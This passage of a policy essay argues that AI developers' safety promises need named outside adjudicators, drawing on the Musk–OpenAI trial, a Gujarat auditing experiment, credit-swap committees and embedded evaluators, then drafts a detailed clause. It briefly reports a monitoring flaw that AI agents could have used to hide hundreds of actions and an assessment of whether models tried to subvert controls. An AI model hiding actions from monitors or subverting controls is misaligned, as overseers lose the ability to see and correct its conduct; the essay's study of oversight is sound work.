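The case also produced evidence that no evaluator would have seen. OpenAI had to hand over private notes that Greg Brockman wrote in November 2017, when he and Altman were assuring Musk that they supported the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a kind of for-profit company. Under California law, a promise that someone never intends to keep can be fraud, and the judge thought the notes could be read as a sign of intent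 to deceive.

The jury never reached that question. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that, after about 90 minutes, jurors found Musk had sued too late because he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and said substantial evidence supported it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for harm as August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

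The trial would not have settled whether the founders had an implied contract anyway, because Musk had dropped that claim in October 2025. The federal case took 21 months from filing to verdict. A developer that names an adjudicator in its promise gives everyone a quicker way to find out whether it has kept that promise, a question the court never answered.

### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

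An outside adjudicator is not independent enough if it works for the company. The best experiment on this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where the law requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with that regulator for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat to a different system.

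| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| Who checked the readings | Usually nobody | Other engineers, who repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only about 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust). The researchers' own engineers took measurements and found that about 59 percent did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors had written down a number that would pass.

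Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants that had not hired them. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions.

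The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the bonus. Measuring dust from a chimney is also much easier than evaluating an AI model. An engineer can repeat a dust reading within days, but two competent, careful evaluators can test the same model and disagree, so repeat checks would discipline AI auditors less. The case for taking the choice of auditor away from the developer is stronger for AI, though, because a vague question gives a friendly auditor more room to help the developer than a dust reading does.

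### How rival banks decide together that a borrower has defaulted

Another way to handle judges who have a stake in the outcome is to put people with opposite interests on one committee and require them to agree. Credit markets have done this since 2009. A credit default swap works like insurance: the seller pays the buyer if a certain company or country defaults. Billions of dollars can depend on whether a missed payment or a forced exchange of bonds counts as a default. Before 2009, each pair of traders had to decide this for itself, and two pairs could decide differently about the same borrower.

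The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, set up a Determinations Committee for each of five regions. A full committee has 15 voting members: ten banks that deal in the contracts and five investment firms. Anyone with such a contract can raise a question, and the members decide it on publicly available information. A decision needs 80 percent of the votes, or 12 of 15, so the ten banks can't reach one without at least two investment firms.

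Four members can block a decision by keeping the committee below 80 percent agreement, but the question then goes to three outside experts. If at least 60 percent of the committee favoured one answer, all three experts must agree to overturn it. If support was lower, two are enough. The committee also publishes how each member voted.

Greece was the best-known test. On 1 March 2012 the European committee decided unanimously that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet triggered the contracts. Eight days later the Greek government used a new law to force reluctant bondholders into the exchange, and the committee decided unanimously that this did trigger them. Sellers then paid out about 2.5 billion dollars. Some investors had feared that the banks would avoid declaring a default because European governments didn't want one. The committee's quick change of answer suggests that it was following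 the definition.

The committees are also criticized because members often hold contracts that gain or lose value depending on their own votes. In recent years, the committees have struggled to fill their seats. The arrangement survives partly because most large banks both buy and sell this protection, so a bank that bends the rules in its favor could later lose money under the same precedent.

A committee of AI developers would lack that balance. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged one another's triggers, a rival might gain from finding that Anthropic had to pause, but each company would know that the others would later judge its own models. They could easily fall into passing one another's models. A drafter who copies the committees would have to give many of the seats to groups that a missed trigger would harm, such as insurers, hospitals or power grid operators. The rule about deadlock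 is easier to copy. If the members can't agree whether a trigger has been met, the question should go to outsiders by a fixed date, and the lack of a decision should not count as a finding that the trigger wasn't met.

The committees also rely on public evidence, which lets any investor check their reasoning. Most evidence about an AI trigger is confidential, so the members would need access to it, and a bank or insurer on the committee might misuse what it learned.

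### The outsiders who now examine AI developers

On 15 October Anthropic gave the first substantial details of the embedded evaluators it had promised in September. Six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

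Anthropic planned three tiers of access for outside assessors. METR has the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms. Assessors in the middle tier get more information, may publish without approval, and can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions.

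Anthropic compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has comparable access, but bank inspectors report to an authority that can fine a bank or order it to change its conduct. METR may say publicly that it believes Anthropic has crossed a threshold, as it came close to doing in November, but Anthropic decides whether it has done so.

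OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms OpenAI agreed with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publicly share results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

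thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the job an adjudicator would have. The assessors also have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

Apollo's work comes closest to a ruling because it will assess four claims that have something like a yes-or-no answer, including whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise a model's abilities meaningfully (Free Press Journal). Apollo could judge the claims in such a document before the run began. Its judgment would bind OpenAI only if the company promised not to start the run if Apollo rejected a claim, and OpenAI has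 made no such promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, has the widest reach. NPR reports that the signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor. According to ITPro, OpenAI has said that its four pilots support its commitments under the Accord, so on OpenAI's reading a few scoped assessments count towards those commitments. The auditor reports its findings, but neither it nor the White House has a stated power to rule that a company's trigger has been met.

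State legislators have worked on the missing rules for auditors, including in Illinois's SB 315, which deals with independent audits of large AI developers. The standard the auditor applies determines what such an audit can settle. If the auditor checks a company against the company's own published framework, and that framework lets the company judge whether it has met a threshold, the auditor can confirm only that the company made the judgment in the way it had described. For the auditor to have a real decision to make, the law or the framework would have to give weight to the auditor's view of whether the threshold had been met.

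California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have gone further by attaching a legal consequence to an outside body's judgment. State-approved private bodies could have certified AI developers against safety standards, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. A body could have ruled against a developer by refusing or withdrawing its certificate, which would have denied it that defence. But the developer could have kept training without a certificate, so the ruling would have affected its legal risk without restricting its conduct.

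The version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about them. The public list would help a drafter choose an adjudicator, but the bill would not give auditors any power over developers.

### The terms of appointment

Who picks the outsider matters a great deal even when every candidate is honest. Suppose that seven in ten qualified experts, on seeing the evidence, would find a trigger met. If the developer has to accept a name drawn at random, it has a 30 percent chance of hearing "not met". If it can sound out three experts in private and hire the one it likes best, the chance that at least one gives the answer it wants is

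1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

A clause can prevent this by naming the adjudicator in advance or by drawing one from a fixed list. When companies in an international dispute can't agree on an arbitrator, their contract often lets a neutral official, such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, choose one. A developer could give the same task to an attorney general or the head of a national academy of sciences.

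Paying evaluators raises the problem that the Gujarat researchers addressed with a central fund. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm and its first named embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. METR's donors can evidently support such work, since they committed about 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026. But donors have their own views about AI and may stop giving. If developers paid into a common pool in proportion to their training compute, and someone else hired the evaluators, no evaluator would owe its fee to the company it was judging.

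Other business between a developer and the outside body can matter more than the fee. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information cited by thezvi. In financial auditing, for example, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, after years of false accounts. Congress then barred auditors of listed companies from selling them most consulting services and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years.

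The adjudicator needs access to staff as well as files. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are probably the best of these, because they were not written for a reviewer. Interviews help only if staff are willing to speak frankly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they thought the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, their colleagues may now say less. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and a clause could also bar the developer from punishing anyone for answering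 the adjudicator's questions.

The adjudicator also needs to be able to publish its answer. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers at least learn where the gap is. Nobody had the job of examining the gap described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence that it did not publish, and METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate. A clause should let the developer remove supporting details but never the finding itself, and it should have the adjudicator judge whether each removal is appropriate.

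The adjudicator's remit should be to decide whether the trigger has been met. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check whether a developer's own assessment supports its conclusion, from robustness assessments, in which they use independent methods. A confirmatory assessor can find the company's view reasonable even when they would have reached the opposite view. On an early-warning threshold, that finding lets the developer carry on in the doubtful cases the threshold exists for. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the company's own, which also leaves the conclusion to the company.

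The adjudicator's time limit, like a waiting period, should start only once the adjudicator has the model and the records, and the promised action should apply if the adjudicator doesn't answer in time. The developer should be able to appeal, but only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, a conflict of interest that the adjudicator hid, or an answer to the wrong question. Courts set aside expert determinations on similar grounds. The promised action should continue during the appeal, since otherwise the developer could appeal just to delay it.

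Finally, the adjudicator may disappear. A nonprofit can run out of money, and a new government can close an institute or change its mission. The clause should name a reserve and specify who chooses a successor if neither is available. It should also stop the developer from removing an adjudicator whose answer it dislikes. A single fixed term, with removal only by the neutral official who made the appointment, would prevent this.

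### Scarce experts, capture, secrecy and delay

Few people can judge a frontier model, and the labs employ most of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed. He is probably right about a general audit, but an adjudicator with one question has far less to review. Suppose that each of the Accord's six signatories had two triggers that needed a ruling twice a year, and that each ruling took eleven weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did. The 24 rulings would take 264 weeks of work, which about five teams of six, or thirty people, could do in a year. Hiring them would still be hard because developers can pay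 in shares.

Outsiders who work inside a company for months may also come to see things its way. Bank regulators have worried about this for decades. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, seven months after hiring her. She said her superiors had pressed her to withdraw a finding that the bank lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit before trial. Rotating the staff helps, as does having a second team repeat some of the work without knowing the first team's answer. The risk is a better argument for these safeguards than for leaving the decision with the developer, whose staff have shared its outlook from the start.

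Developers have good reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators reduce that risk when they work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's six do at Anthropic. Rivals would also learn much less from a ruling that the trigger has been met than from a hundred-page report on how the company speeds up its research.

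An outside ruling takes longer than an internal one, but if the developer's own findings of danger take effect at once, the delay matters only when the developer wants to go ahead. Even then, an interim ruling can come fairly quickly. The International Chamber of Commerce, which administers commercial arbitrations, gives its emergency arbitrators 15 days from receiving the file to make an order. An adjudicator with staff already on site could probably issue a provisional ruling as quickly.

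It is harder to say whether a small nonprofit has any right to stop a company. METR has been careful not to claim such authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and argued that evaluators should have formal arrangements. When a developer names an adjudicator in its own promise, the developer grants the authority, and the adjudicator only holds it to what it said. That is enough for a promise to pause a training run. It is much less convincing for a decision that would reshape a whole industry, such as ordering the largest developer to help a rival, because customers, employees and competitors would bear the consequences without having agreed to the adjudicator. This authority also doesn't cover developers that have made no promise. Only a legislature can give an outside body power over unwilling companies,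 and most current arrangements depend on the companies' consent.

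## Drafting a complete clause and testing it on hard cases

A panel ruling on OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival would have no right to evidence, no deadline, and no definition of "value-aligned." The redraft below fills those gaps. It is an illustration that no developer has adopted or proposed, and anyone drafting a real clause would have to defend each number. "The Company" is OpenAI.

### The redrafted clause

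1. Qualifying project. A company, public body or partnership qualifies if it has published the conditions under which it will stop training a model. In the past year it must also have let an outside evaluator test its most capable model, released or not, and publish the results. No court or regulator may have found in the past two years that it broke its own safety rules. Four panel members can exclude a project that passes, if they explain in writing why helping it would make a catastrophe more likely.
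2. Milestone. A named testing body keeps a secret set of jobs that people do at a computer. The jobs come from 40 occupations, and each takes a skilled person at least a week. The milestone is a system that completes more than half of them without help.
3. Early warning. The panel meets within 14 days when any developer's public model, or any Company model, released or not, completes a quarter of the jobs. It then votes every six months. Without a warning, it votes once a year.
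4. Forecast. Each member writes down the chance that each qualifying project, and the Company, will reach the milestone within two years. The median counts. The Company is ahead of a project only if its own median is at least 10 points higher, and members disregard any training run that the Company started after the warning.
5. Evidence. Within 14 days of a warning, and before every later vote, the Company hands over its training records for the past two years, its models' scores on the jobs, its internal forecasts and its statements to investors about progress. The panel can read internal messages and interview any employee in private. A senior officer signs that the record is complete.
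6. Panel. The president of a national academy of sciences appoints three members, and the attorney general who supervises the Company's nonprofit appoints two. Each appoints a reserve. Members serve one five-year term. They may not work for, advise, own shares in or take money from any AI developer during that term or for two years before and after it. The Company pays into a fund that the academy manages.
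7. Time limit. The panel rules within 45 days of receiving the signed record. If it is late, stage 2 applies until it rules.
8. Default. If the Company withholds an item, the panel assumes that the item would have counted against it. If no signed record arrives within 30 days, the panel votes without one, and the Company does not count as ahead of anyone.
9. Publication. The panel publishes its forecasts, reasons and any dissent within a week. The Company can ask it to remove trade secrets but not a finding, and the panel lists what it removed.
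10. Actions. The Company takes the steps in the table. Steps that need a project's consent or a regulator's approval wait for it, and the Company applies for approval within 30 days of a warning. All other steps start at once.
11. Force. The Company signs the clause as an agreement with the attorney general, who can enforce the panel's rulings in court and must consent to any change. The panel can revise the test and the percentages once a year, but never between a warning and a ruling.

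| Stage | When it starts | What the Company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model reaches the early-warning level | Offers its safety and security methods to every developer at that level, qualifying or not. Starts no training run larger than its largest so far until the panel first rules |
| 2 | A qualifying project's median is at least 25 percent, or the panel is late | Keeps to that size limit and moves a fifth of its research computing to safety |
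| 3 | A qualifying project's median is at least 40 percent and the Company is not ahead | Stops training new frontier models, moves its research computing to safety and offers the project staff and computing power |

If only three members are at 40 percent or above, stage 3 applies but the panel votes again after 90 days. If two projects reach stage 3 with medians within 10 points of each other, the Company gives both the same safety help and helps neither make its models more capable. Stage 3 ends when two votes in a row fail to meet its condition.

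### Reasons for the main terms

OpenAI's GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes close to testing for the Charter's "economically valuable work". But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the announcement and system card when it launched GPT-6 Astra. GDPval also scores one-off tasks rather than jobs that people hold for months. The redraft therefore uses longer jobs and has someone other than OpenAI run the test. Limiting the test to computer work narrows the Charter's definition, but it settles whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

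Half of the jobs is only double a quarter of them, which may be too little margin if scores jump between models. The yearly vote is there in case the test misses something.

The evidence term is specific because a general promise of access can leave out a lot, as OpenAI's assessors have found. The four organisations it appointed in November have no access to its internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information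 from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Any of these may be a good reason in a particular case. Under the redraft, the Company can still refuse access, but refusing has a consequence for it.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the model for the clause's publication terms. According to thezvi, it lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. An earlier pilot had weaker terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its AI agents and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

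The conflict rules are stricter than usual, but the idea is familiar to developers. OpenAI included conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for the November assessments.

### Five hard cases

The table shows what OpenAI would have to do under each version.

| Case | 2018 clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is ahead but has poor safety | Nothing | Offer safety methods and go on competing |
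| A rival is ahead but refuses help, or the law forbids it | Arguably nothing, since there is no agreement to carry out | Stop its own frontier training and keep the offer open |
| The panel splits three to two | There is no panel, so OpenAI decides | Follow the median, with a second vote after 90 days |
| OpenAI withholds data | Nothing | Accept a ruling that assumes the data were unfavourable |
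| Two rivals are within months of each other | Unclear, since the clause refers to one project | Stop its own frontier training and give both the same safety help |

OpenAI would be right not to help a reckless rival build AGI. Under the redraft, OpenAI still has to offer the rival its safety methods, and the rival learns from the panel's reasons which test it failed. The rival could pass two of the three tests within months by publishing its stopping conditions and giving an evaluator access.

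A reckless rival that meets the written criteria is a harder problem. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI isn't a finding, so a developer in OpenAI's position would still qualify until a court ruled. Four panel members could exclude it, but if only three thought it reckless, OpenAI would have to help a developer that most of the panel distrusted. A simple majority rule would avoid this, but a panel that didn't want to order the largest developer to stop could then more easily exclude the rival instead.

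Competition law makes the second case likely. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) analyses the assist clause under the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition, which carries fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Joining the leader's research requires an agreement, which could break the ban. A company that slows down alone, or moves its researchers to safety work, is outside the ban if it decides independently and doesn't discuss timing or method with the leader. The redraft separates these steps, so a refusal or a legal obstacle blocks only the help.

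One conflict remains however the clause is worded. Regulators are more likely to allow the help if plenty of other companies are still competing, but then the help does less to calm the race. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22. They advise starting cooperation as early as possible, because regulators worry most about rivals who join forces when both are close to launching a product. The 2018 clause takes effect only at that point, whereas stage 1 comes sooner.

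Exact wording may also add an antitrust risk. In a 2016 case on container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had broken competition rules just by publicly announcing future price rises, because the announcements showed competitors what to expect. Rivals can learn much more about OpenAI's plans from a clause with dates and percentages than from "case-by-case agreements".

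American law is no clearer. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among labs to slow down could count as restricting output, and lists export controls as a separate problem, which could matter if the leading project were foreign. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the existing guidance, a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats, doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or release timing. This is why the redraft makes OpenAI apply within 30 days of a warning, before anyone knows whether the help will be due.

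A three-to-two split isn't a sign that the panel has failed. Suppose, as in the earlier example of choosing an expert, that seven in ten qualified people would find the condition met, and that five of them judge independently. A majority of the five would find it met 84 percent of the time:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

The five members would split three to two, in either direction, in about 44 percent of cases. When they do, a single percentage point in one forecast can decide the outcome. If the forecasts are 10, 15, 40, 45 and 50 percent, the median is 40 and OpenAI has to stop training. If the middle member had said 39, only stage 2 would have applied, and OpenAI would have had to limit the size of its training runs and move a fifth of its research computing to safety. The second vote gives that member time to reconsider, but it also gives OpenAI 90 days to try to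 persuade her.

When OpenAI withholds data, the ruling depends on what is missing. If it refuses to show how its unreleased models score, the panel assumes that they are no better than the public ones, so OpenAI can't claim to be ahead. This works only when the panel knows that data is missing. To learn about a model that appears in no record, the panel needs the internal messages, the private interviews and an officer who risks a penalty for signing a false statement.

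OpenAI could also hand over too much material. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. The redraft gives the panel 45 days and a short list, but the panel will need its own staff.

With two close rivals, the redraft takes one company out of the race and leaves the other two in it. If all three had signed the same clause and their medians were 45, 48 and 50, each would face a rival above 40 percent without being 10 points ahead of it. All three would then have to stop training and offer help to companies that had also stopped. The pause might be welcome, but it would last only until a developer that had signed nothing caught up.

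### What the redraft can't fix

The panel can demand OpenAI's records but not the rival's, so it might forecast 30 percent for a rival with a much better unreleased model when the true probability was 80 percent. Evaluators who had tested that model could help if their contracts allowed it. The second qualifying test gives some reason to grant evaluators access, but only to rivals that want OpenAI's help.

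A clause also cannot make people stay. If stage 3 began, OpenAI's researchers could leave for companies that were still training, as most of them threatened to do in 2023 when the board dismissed Altman. Some might join the leading project, which would at least be a kind of assistance.

The redraft also doesn't cover what happens if the project builds AGI. The project would owe OpenAI and the public nothing in return for the help. A fuller version would offer help only if the project accepted outside limits on how it uses the system. Getting the project to agree would bring back the negotiation that let the 2018 clause drift.

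### A checklist for any clause

A reader who has ten minutes with a promise can ask these questions in any order.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could a stranger tell today whether the trigger has been met? | Words such as "close", "significant" or "safely", with no test behind them |
| How many separate conditions must all be true? | A string of conditions, each easy to deny |
| Who wins if the evidence is unclear? | The promised action waits until somebody shows the danger |
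| Who decides? | "We", or a panel that the promisor will choose later |
| What must the promisor hand over? | Access "as agreed", or "relevant information" |
| When is the answer due? | No date, or a clock that the promisor starts |
| What happens if no answer comes? | The clause doesn't mention it |
| What exactly must the promisor do, and for how long? | "Should", "consider" or "work with", and no end point |
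| Who sees the finding? | The promisor can edit it or hold it back |
| Who can change the promise, and who can enforce it? | The promisor can change it alone, and nobody outside has the right to sue |

In September 2026, OpenAI made a promise about fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI without people. "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely," the company wrote, according to Business Today.

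The promise works well when evidence is unclear, because not going ahead is the default and anyone who wants to proceed has to make the case. But it gives no test for "safely". "Fully autonomous" leaves a loophole, since a company could have one employee approve each step without understanding it, and the work would no longer be fully autonomous. "We" might mean OpenAI or humanity, and "should" expresses only an opinion about what is right. OpenAI added that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", which suggests an outside adjudicator such as a legislature, but it didn't name one or say how that body would be asked.

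OpenAI could fix most of this with two sentences. The first would say that OpenAI will not let an AI system choose or start a training run for a more capable model until a named agency has published a finding that people can detect a failure and stop the run. The second would say that an employee's approval counts as human control only if the employee has explained in writing what the run is for. OpenAI would still need to specify how to measure "more capable."

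### "Nobody will sign this"

A developer gains little by replacing a promise it can interpret itself with one it can't. The objection is probably right as a prediction about stage 3 in the near future.

Developers do sign exact terms when the other side has something they need. Microsoft got an expert panel into its contract with OpenAI in October 2025. The two companies dropped it six months later, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer has even a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. Also in October 2025, OpenAI needed California's consent to its restructuring and agreed that within a year its nonprofit would appoint a director who didn't sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

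The *OpenAI Report Card* grades this as meeting the minimum but "not the intent", because the two boards still overlap almost entirely. OpenAI did only what the precise term required, so California had to ask for a majority of independent directors if it wanted one. California's lawsuit may offer another chance to bargain, since companies often accept terms in a settlement that they would not volunteer.

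A developer would also sign more readily if its rivals signed too. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But Hua and Belfield advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to adopt an assist clause, because that could turn separate promises into an illegal agreement. A government would have to ask them instead, and American officials have shown little enthusiasm for loosening antitrust rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss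 AI Safety* describes a Senate proposal for a narrow exemption that covers sharing information about threats such as loss of control, but stepping aside for a rival goes far beyond sharing information.

A company could start with stage 1, which requires some safety research and delays its largest run by about two months. If it refuses even stage 1 while keeping a vaguer promise on its website, that is some evidence of how it interprets the vaguer promise. The refusal isn't proof, because directors may honestly fear that shareholders will sue.

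### "The terms will be out of date"

Altman made a version of this objection in September when he said the older safety policies had served their purpose, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. The oldest was three years old.

Most of the redraft doesn't depend on the state of the technology. The appointment rules, the deadlines and the rule on withheld evidence would work as well for a kind of AI not yet invented. The job test and the percentages will become outdated, so the panel revises them every year and votes even if the test shows nothing. The qualifying tests may become outdated too. If every developer had an outside evaluator on site, the second test would no longer separate careful projects from careless ones, and the panel would have to rely on its power to exclude.

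Vague terms also go out of date, and it's harder to notice than when a numerical threshold does. People can see that a threshold has failed because every model passes the test or none does. OpenAI's Charter still defines AGI by economically valuable work, but the company's president called AGI a "spiritual concept" at the launch of Astra. The word lost its use as a trigger without anyone amending the definition.

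An outdated number can still cause a false alarm. If the job test proved easier than real work, the panel would meet too early, and OpenAI would hold back its largest training run for about two months before learning that no rival was close. Anthropic accepted a similar delay in November, though no clause required it.
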